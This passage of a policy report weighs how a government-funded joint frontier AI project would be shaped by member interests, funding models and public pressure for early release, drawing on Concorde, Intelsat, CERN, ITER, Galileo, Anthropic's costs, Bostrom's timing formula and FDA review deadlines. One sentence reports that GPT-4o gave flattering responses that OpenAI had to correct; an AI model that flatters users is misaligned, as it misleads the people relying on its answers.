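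The members' actions outside the boardroom are more informative. AT&T's foreign partners wanted the new cable of 1968. Later, the telephone administrations of 20 European countries became joint owners of TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, according to the FCC (1984). In the 1990s Intelsat lost much of its ordinary telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables, some of which its own members owned.

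The same conflict existed inside COMSAT, whose telephone-company shareholders elected six of its 15 directors. One was Ted Westfall of ITT, which had interests in both cables and satellites. He said in COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Ted Westfall* (1985) that there was "no question" that this was a conflict of interest. When the board discussed COMSAT's plans to sell directly to ITT's customers, he and his colleague left the room. ITT later sold its shares, partly because it had no say on the subjects it cared about most.

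Wasserman (1979), in *Satellite communications*, calls the result "pre-emptive underdevelopment". He or she argues that the American government, the telephone companies and the European governments agreed to develop satellites fast enough to discourage rival systems, but not so well that they would threaten the members' other businesses. This is a doctoral thesis defending a strong position, and four generations of satellites in four years are hard to square with underdevelopment. Still, the argument explains how members could be in a hurry to start a service but reluctant to let it grow.

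### What the members wanted and who could stop them

The three projects brought their members different returns, and gave them different ways out.

| | Concorde | Airbus | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members wanted | Work for their aircraft industries and half the proceeds of sales | Repayment from deliveries, and factories at home | Circuits, a return on capital and, for the United States, a political success |
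| Who could stop it | Both governments together | A government could refuse the next loan, and the company could end production | The United States could block major decisions until 1973; after that it needed support from other members |
| Who set the safety rules | Aviation authorities, including those of the two sponsors | European and foreign aviation authorities | Launch authorities, with little danger to the public from the service itself |
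| Effect on pace | Hasty commitment, late service, long persistence | Persistence, with delays from shared work | Fast start and rapid replacement of satellites |

These cases suggest that governments that invest together accept delays much more readily than the loss of the project. None of the three projects is known to have cut a safety test short so that members could collect their returns earlier. But aviation regulators would not have let Concorde or the A380 carry passengers without the tests, and a faulty communications satellite mostly harms its owners. The cases therefore cannot show how members would behave if they had to approve a dangerous product themselves.

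An outside authority doesn't guarantee caution, either. On July 25, 2000, a Concorde ran over a strip of metal on a runway near Paris. A tyre burst, debris struck the wing, and fuel caught fire. The crash killed 113 people. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated Concorde tyres, six of which had punctured fuel tanks. British and French authorities had ordered some changes but kept the aircraft flying, and they withdrew its certificates only after the crash. Their governments had paid for Concorde, although British Airways was a private company by the time of the crash.

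### What a joint AI project's charter would have to reveal

The terms of a joint AI project's charter would determine which of these histories applied to it, and the most important term is the formula for member returns. Intelsat members invested in proportion to their use, so a member that wanted higher profits also faced higher bills. Forethought's AI plan gives the founding countries fixed stakes, so a country that owned 15% of the project but accounted for only 3% of its use would gain from higher sales and prices in a way that few Intelsat members could. The charter would also need to say whether members could sell their shares and whether they would receive dividends by a certain date, because either would make the timing of a release matter more to them.

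An AI charter would also need a rule for when members disagree about continuing. Under the Concorde treaty, work went on unless both countries agreed to stop. An AI charter could reverse this by requiring a fresh vote before each training run, with no penalty for a member that voted no or left. Who would pay the contractors after a halt matters just as much. If the project owed its cloud provider $50 billion whether or not it trained another model, members might continue for the same reason Britain did.

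The charter, or at least a public register attached to it, should also list members' other business interests. A government whose companies sell older models might want to delay a better one, as cable owners might have wanted to delay satellites. A government whose companies make chips might want larger training runs. Members could follow Westfall's example and leave the room when a decision affects those interests, but if half of them had to leave, too few might remain to vote.

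Finally, the charter would have to say who decides that a model is safe, and whether that body has a share in the revenue. The A380's wing had to meet a numerical strength requirement that its makers could not change. Nobody has an equally reliable numerical standard for a frontier model. If the charter let its members set one after the model was finished, they would already know how much money a stricter standard would cost them.

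## Whether governments could fund frontier AI without product revenue

If a treaty barred a joint project from selling anything, member governments would have to replace the revenue from customers, which now covers nearly the whole cost. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $34.5 billion, for an operating loss of $1.26 billion. At that rate, it would spend about $46 billion a year. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion from investors by October and still had $131 billion of it.

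### What a project without customers would pay for

The $46 billion figure is already too low because spending is rising so fast. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan, which is $70 billion a year at that rate. Some of the quarter's expenses would not recur in a government project. About $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Another $5 billion went to computing under short-term commitments, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, as Rijo reports. A project with assured funding could sign multi-year contracts from the start.

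It would also avoid most of the cost of serving customers, though at Anthropic that is the smaller part of the computing bill. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third of it for customers. The $2.4 billion that Kahn reported for serving them is 27% of that bill. (His figure of $9.7 billion for developing future models exceeds the whole bill, so it presumably includes other costs, such as salaries.) The share varies from year to year, and Epoch AI estimated from press reports that serving customers took about 40% of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

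At 27%, a project without customers would save about $7 billion of the $46 billion. The same calculation for the third quarter, without the donation charge, leaves about $51 billion a year. The project would also save on sales staff and billing, but it would have to pay its researchers entirely in cash because it would have no shares to give them. If members wanted their hospitals and ministries to use the models for free, the project would have to pay the serving costs after all, with no income to cover them.

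OpenAI's figures suggest a similar sum. According to capefearadvisors, it spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13.07 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, and that in 2025 it split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users. If that split still holds, its research needs about $25 billion of computing a year. Anthropic's third-quarter figures imply about $29 billion.

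The hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, spend far more than this. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that their capital spending on AI would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. Governments would not need to match that, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

### A budget that goes out of date

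Governments would take years to negotiate a treaty, and the cost of frontier AI would change in the meantime. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives its revenue as $4.6 billion, which implies costs of about $13 billion. A treaty that fixed the budget at that level would have covered little more than a quarter of Anthropic's 2026 costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

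About $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due before the end of 2030, an average of $105 billion a year. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted $630 billion in computing contracts and found that the company cannot cancel about 70% of that amount. If governments absorbed Anthropic into a joint project, they might therefore take on about $441 billion in bills before setting a budget.

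Forethought's warning about a $1 trillion training run assumes that recent growth in computing continues. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He said public estimates had typically been too high, though he still called computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

Those 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or about one day's spending for Anthropic. This assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. At that speed, the operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Most of the research money evidently goes to other work. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research computing at all three companies it studied, with the rest going to work such as experiments.

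Kaplan's statement makes a publicly funded project look more affordable, but it also suggests that a monopoly would be harder to enforce. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission only for training runs above 10^27 operations, ten times more than most of those Claude models used, so anyone could have legally trained them without permission. To enforce a monopoly, the project would probably have to lower that limit.

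A sole developer also has some control over how fast its costs grow. Anthropic and OpenAI raise their spending partly to keep up with each other. Without rivals, a project could hold its budget at $50 billion and progress more slowly, unless its members wanted the much larger training runs that Forethought recommends.

### What governments pay for joint science now

CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. The European Space Agency had a budget of about €7.7 billion in 2025, part of it from the European Union. The cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor being built in France, is harder to estimate because its members mostly contribute parts rather than money. The EU set aside about €5.6 billion for ITER for 2021–2027, or €800 million a year. It bears about 45% of the construction cost, so the whole project may use about €1.8 billion a year. Together the three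 cost roughly $12 billion a year, about a quarter of $46 billion.

CERN's members split its budget according to national income, averaged over recent years. This means they don't have to argue about shares every year, but they can still argue about the total. In 1996, less than two years after the members approved the Large Hadron Collider, Germany announced that it would cut its payments by about 9% because of the cost of reunification. The members reduced CERN's budget and let it borrow to keep the project going. The collider started in 2008, three years later than planned in 1996, though technical problems caused delays too. Because CERN had no product to release early, a shortage of money could only delay the collider.

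Every ESA member pays for the science programme according to national income, but chooses which other programmes to join and how much to contribute. In November 2025 ministers pledged a record €22.1 billion, mostly for the next three years. Governments expect ESA to place contracts with their own industries roughly in proportion to what they pay. Optional funding lets a reluctant government stay out without blocking the others, but it also lets a programme start without enough money. In 2008 ministers subscribed about €850 million to ExoMars, a mission to put a rover on Mars, which needed about €1.2 billion. ESA looked for partners and lost two, NASA in 2012 and Russia in 2022. The rover was originally meant to launch in 2011 and will not launch before 2028.

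If an AI project copied the European Space Agency's funding model, members might fund medical models well but underfund safety testing. Safety testing would therefore have to be one of the programmes that all members must fund.

ITER's members have fixed shares, about 9% each for China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and they contribute most of their shares as components rather than cash. This lets each government spend the money at home, which makes the funding easier to get through its parliament. But a late or faulty part can delay the whole project. In 2022 ITER found defects in large components that members had already delivered, and repairs took years. Cash can also fall short, as when the American government asked Congress for $160 million for ITER for 2008 and got $10.7 million.

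Under Forethought's treaty, countries could also contribute goods instead of money. The Netherlands could supply chip-making machines and South Korea memory chips, both of which are scarce. These contributions would help more with building data centres than with running them, since staff and electricity have to be paid for with money.

### European budgets for a "CERN for AI"

Published budgets for a European "CERN for AI" vary enormously because the name refers to different projects. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a new institution that would cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is about €11 billion a year, which is more than the European Space Agency's budget but about a quarter of what Anthropic spends.

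Two European Commission plans from 2025 put public money into AI, but neither would pay for a frontier developer that sold nothing. The first, announced in February, sought €20 billion for several very large data centres, called AI gigafactories, that researchers and companies would share. The Commission compared this plan to a CERN for AI, but it relies on private investors as well as public money, so the data centres would need paying users. The second, a pilot called RAISE that started in November, gives scientists computing power, data and funding for AI research. Its first budget was €107 million, less than Anthropic spends in a day.

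### Galileo and the investors who wanted a guarantee

The EU planned to build Galileo, its satellite navigation system, largely with private money, but ended up paying for it all itself. In the early 2000s the European Commission wanted a private company to put up about two-thirds of the €2.1 billion needed to deploy 30 satellites, and to earn the money back from users over about 20 years. The American GPS signal was free, so it was unclear who would pay for a European one.

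Two groups of companies competed for the concession until they merged their bids in 2005, leaving the Commission with a single bidder. The companies wanted the public to bear much of the risk of low revenue, and they quarrelled over how to divide the work. They missed a final deadline in May 2007, and the EU's transport ministers ended the negotiations in June. In November, governments agreed to fund the whole system, at a cost of €3.4 billion up to 2013, partly from unspent farm subsidies.

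Galileo was then publicly funded, so it had no investors waiting for a return and did not need sales. Its basic signal is free. Service still did not begin until December 2016, eight years after the original target.

Commercial success makes full public funding harder to defend for frontier AI than it was for the satellite navigation system Galileo. Governments took over Galileo because investors would not accept the risk, but investors have been eager to take that risk in frontier AI. A finance minister told that a joint project needed $46 billion a year from taxpayers would ask why it couldn't sell shares, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

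### Dividing $46 billion among nine countries

The nine founding members in Forethought's proposal could share the cost in proportion to national income, as CERN's members do. The table uses rounded 2025 GDP figures as a stand-in for national income.

| Country | National income, $ trillion | Yearly payment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.6 | 27.3 |
| Germany | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3.8 |
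| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Netherlands | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| New Zealand | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each country would pay about 0.09% of its national income, which it could easily afford, but the sums are large compared with existing science budgets. The American share would exceed NASA's budget of about $25 billion, and Germany would pay roughly fifteen times what it gives CERN. Even a single $1 trillion training run would cost about 2% of the nine countries' combined income for one year.

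Forethought proposes that members invest in proportion to their shares instead. If the founders paid the entire $46 billion this way, the United States would pay $35.7 billion and the other eight countries $10.3 billion. Dividing the cost by income would raise the eight countries' total to $18.7 billion. Those countries would probably want more votes in return, and the United States might refuse to give up its majority.

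### Four ways to make the money last

An endowment is a fund that the members pay into once to support the project. At a return of 4% above inflation, providing $46 billion a year would take $1.15 trillion to continue forever, or $373 billion to last ten years. No parliament could then threaten to stop the money. But if costs doubled each year, the $373 billion would run out in the fourth year. The fund's managers would also have to avoid shares in chip makers and cloud companies, since their prices might rise when the project released a model.

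Legislatures could instead approve several years' money at once. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $50 billion for the semiconductor industry over five years. A later Congress has to pass a law to cancel unspent money of this kind, whereas it can end a project funded annually by doing nothing. Governments might also turn their grants into investments. In August 2025 the Trump administration used CHIPS Act grants it had not yet paid to Intel as part of the payment for a government stake of about 10% in the company. Governments that gave grants to a joint AI project might likewise seek shares in it later.

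A levy on AI use would charge the industry rather than general taxpayers, much as AT&T's licence contract charged telephone callers for research. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rates, so a levy on them alone would have to be 43% to raise $46 billion. If the joint project replaced them, much of that revenue would disappear. A charge of just under 7% on the hyperscalers' AI capital spending would raise about the same amount, but the nine founders could not tax all of it. A levy would make the project's income depend on total AI use rather than on whether its latest model was ready, though the project would still have some incentive to release a popular model.

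Users could also pay fixed fees that did not depend on releases. A hospital might sign a five-year contract, at the same price each year, for whatever models the project had already judged safe. Withholding a model would not reduce revenue until the contract came up for renewal. If a fifth of the contracts expired each year, the project would lose only a fifth of its fees even in a year when nobody renewed. The project would still be selling its models, but with much less pressure to sell something new. The fees could supplement the governments' contributions if those fell short.

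A promise to cover any overspending would be simpler than all four, but it would create the soft budget constraint that Kornai criticised.

### Why a yearly budget has deadlines too

A project that depends on annual funding needs to show results every year. In 1993 the US House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the International Space Station. Later that year Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. NASA later set a February 2004 deadline for the station partly to reassure Congress.

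Relying on nine legislatures would make the problem worse. If each had a 3% chance of failing to pay in a given year, there would be a 24% chance that at least one failed. The project could survive without New Zealand's money, but losing America's would cut its income by 59%.

Legislators don't necessarily need a release, though. A company's customers pay for a model they can use, whereas a budget committee might accept a demonstration, a published discovery or a new data centre. Annual budgets may therefore put more pressure on a project to advance its capabilities than to release them. They could also lead it to do its work in a worse order. ITER long planned to produce its first plasma in 2025, in little more than a brief test of an unfinished machine. In 2024 its managers dropped that milestone and chose to start in 2034 with a more complete reactor. An AI project with less secure funding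 might have kept the early demonstration.

### How much, and for how long

A project at Anthropic's late-2026 scale would need about $50 billion a year if it sold nothing. Its member governments would have to commit the money for longer than the longest delay its directors might want. If the directors need a year to train a model and up to two years to test it, and the governments need another two years to agree on the next budget, the shortest useful commitment is five years. Negotiations for the next commitment would have to start in the third year.

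Five years at $50 billion a year comes to $250 billion. A reserve of $30 billion would cover one year in which the United States paid nothing. Spread over the five years, the total of $280 billion is about 0.11% of the founders' income each year. With that much promised in advance, the project would have no financial need to sell a model before its testers had finished.

This holds only if the members accept a flat budget while computing becomes cheaper and methods improve. If they wanted to match the $105 billion a year that Anthropic has promised its suppliers, computing alone would cost more than $500 billion over the five years. If they wanted training runs three or ten times larger than anyone else would attempt, the money could run out before the five years ended, and selling a finished model would be the quickest way to get more.

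## Whether the public and member states would press for early release

Suppose governments gave a joint project five years of funding in advance, barred it from selling anything and stopped everyone else from training frontier models. The project finishes a model that could help doctors treat cancer, and its testers want six months to look for dangers. If the model would save 100 patients a day, about 18,000 people who might have lived would die during the test. Their families would know to blame the project, because no other organisation could have supplied the model.

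Public pressure for early release depends on people knowing what the model can do, since patients can't campaign for a treatment they have never heard of. But several governments would find it hard to keep such a model secret, and a project that needed to impress its legislators might not want to.

### How many lives a delay costs

Nick Bostrom has written about what is lost by delay for more than 20 years. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that every second of delay in settling other galaxies loses an enormous number of possible future lives, but that human extinction would lose all of them. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so anyone who values future people as much as present ones should put safety far ahead of speed.

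In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks what would be best for people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

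The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it added one year, which would still be a great medical achievement, the limit would be about 2.4%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas a project's directors would be choosing how long to test. For them, Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay in years:

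t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every year, the best delay is about two and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. If safety work reduces the risk by only 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, because people keep dying while the risk falls slowly.

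Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would build the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the finished system. His argument therefore gives a project more reason to hurry development than release, and it would often support the testers who wanted six months.

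He also warns that an international body with no competitors might wait too long. If the people who decide are never very old or very sick, they and their successors may always prefer to wait. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. On this view, a patients' campaign could correct a bias in the project's decisions.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes the main objection, that Bostrom leaves out future generations and mostly ignores what living people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. Bostrom does say that his analysis sets aside future people and doesn't by itself support any policy.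 But a politician who wanted an early release could easily quote the 170,000 deaths a day and leave out those qualifications.

### Patients against the drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) resembles a project with no rivals and nothing to sell, because no other agency can approve medicines for the American market and it earns nothing from those it approves. It reviews other organisations' products, so its history is a guide to release decisions but not to how fast a project would build new models.

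The FDA's most famous success was delaying approval of the sedative thalidomide. In 1960 and 1961, its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more safety data while the company pressed her to approve the drug. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress tightened the rules for new drugs.

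AIDS patients wanted earlier access to experimental drugs. On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand protesters gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand it, and police arrested about 180 of them. Later that month the agency announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases, although the White House had asked for a plan before the protest.

Organised patients seem to have influenced the agency more generally. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs sooner for diseases with richer patient organisations and more press coverage. This suggests that a small group that cares strongly can speed up a decision even if most people have no opinion about it.

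Patients can also help a drug win approval against the advice of an agency's own experts. In 2016, parents of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, campaigned for a drug called eteplirsen, whose main trial had included 12 boys. The FDA's review team opposed approval, mainly because it doubted the drug worked, and an outside panel narrowly voted against it. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved it anyway. According to an internal FDA report, she had warned that without approval the company would lack the money to continue its studies. So a company's finances can affect an agency that has no financial stake in the decision.

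### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies a fee for each application. The agency could use the money to hire more reviewers, and in return it promised to decide most applications by a deadline. The first targets were 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority ones. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that the standard target fell to 10 months in 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

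The extra reviewers account for some of this speed, so shorter reviews were not necessarily less careful. No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, and it can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, which gives the agency a reason to keep the companies satisfied. As Harvard Magazine recounts, critics warned from the start that the law would make the FDA too dependent on the companies' money.

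In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines affected safety. They used approval times for new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

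| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline as for other drugs. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of the drugs approved just before the deadline would be. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the confidence interval is wide, and the true figure in this example could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

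FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the link with safety was not statistically significant after they corrected them. Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their conclusion. In 2012, he and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Some of the difference may arise because doubtful drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still undecided when the deadline approaches.

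Even if the deadlines let some dangerous drugs through, the law may have saved lives overall. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety had taken at most 56,000. The FDA can take a bad drug off the market, so each mistake does limited damage. The same calculation could give a very different result for an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, or whose weights the project had published.

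The deadlines came from a bargain with drug companies as well as from patients' campaigns, so the study doesn't measure the effect of public pressure alone. But it shows how outside demand could become a lasting rule. If a joint project's members got tired of waiting for models, they might offer it money for more testers in exchange for a promise to decide on each model within six months. The testers would have more help, but the deadline might also lead them to approve a model in the fifth month that they would otherwise have kept studying.

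### Most Americans want AI to slow down

Unlike the AIDS protesters, the American public as a whole does not favor speed. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked people about the speed of AI. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll that made voters choose between caution and speed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked about a pause. That survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building uncontrolled AI.

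| Survey | Date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, or not sure | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
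| Balara | Published December 18, 2025 | Registered voters | Develop carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Bryson Gillette | September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in support |

The first two surveys are the best guide, because their questions offered no argument for either answer. The question about a pause is less neutral, since few people want to oppose safety, and respondents had already read about the benefits and risks of advanced AI. Even so, all four results point in the same direction. In AP-NORC's poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly.

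Public opinion on AI differs between countries that might join a project. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The question wasn't about speed, but the answers suggest that some member governments would face a much less worried public than others.

### People who want a slowdown also use the products

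In the February survey by Pew Research Center, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, and 20% of all adults used them for medical advice. Since 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, at least 12% of adults both used chatbots and held that view. A person can rely on today's chatbot and still want the next one to be released later.

People also distinguish between AI and what it might achieve. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. At least close to half of the respondents must have both agreed with that and supported a pause.

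CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were hopeful about scientific advances.

Patients could hope for cures and still not accept an AI doctor early. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than people. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human.

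A single developer might face more public pressure when it tried to withdraw a faulty model than when it delayed a new one, because users defend a product most strongly once they have it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model whose flattering responses it had needed to correct that spring. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

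### What governments ask for

In 2025 and early 2026, governments asked for a share of AI's benefits more often than they asked for AI to be released sooner. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement calling for wider access to AI. African governments meeting in Kigali that April proposed a $60 billion fund to develop AI on their continent. In July, Brazil, India, China and the other BRICS countries called for developing countries to have fair access to AI. India hosted the next summit in February 2026, where one working group dealt with sharing AI resources and another with economic growth and social good.

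Richer countries had similar aims. Britain's AI plan of January 2025 promised economic growth and better public services, including health care. Estonia arranged for secondary school students to use a version of ChatGPT.

These requests are mostly about who gets AI and what it costs. A country can ask for cheaper computing power without asking anyone to shorten a safety test. But if there were only one developer, countries that wanted access could end up pressing for faster release. If a country had given up its own frontier project in return for access to the joint one, as Forethought proposes for non-members, it could say that a long delay broke the agreement.

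The American government does want speed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. This pressure comes from rivalry between states, and it would weaken if China joined the project or stopped competing. But in December 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building new data centres, and more than 100 British parliamentarians had by then backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

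### More pressure on release than on new models

Most voters, at least in the United States, would probably be content for a joint project to train new models more slowly. But patients and other people with an urgent need would probably press it to release a finished model that could help them. This second group would be smaller but could have more influence on a particular decision, as the drug regulator's history suggests. After a serious accident, the public might oppose release altogether.

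The project could meet some of this demand without releasing the model. Patients want treatment, so the project's staff could use the model to find promising drugs and send them to ordinary clinical trials. The project could also let a few hospitals use the model under supervision. But if staff produced cures this way, the public might start to press the project to develop a more capable model that could find more of them.

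Existing surveys cover AI in general, so they can't settle how strong these pressures would be. In a better survey, researchers would describe a finished model that could improve cancer treatment but whose testers want six more months, and ask whether to release it now or wait. They could vary the number of patients it might save and the size of the risk, and put the same question to cancer patients and to the public in each member country. They could also ask separately whether the project should begin training a more powerful model.

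Once a project existed, its records would be better evidence than any survey. If it released medical models earlier than its testers advised but held other models for as long as they advised, public demand would be a likely cause. Letters from patients' groups, questions in parliament and the minutes of release meetings could help confirm this. An independent reviewer could also check whether approvals clustered just before promised dates, and whether the models approved then caused more problems after release.
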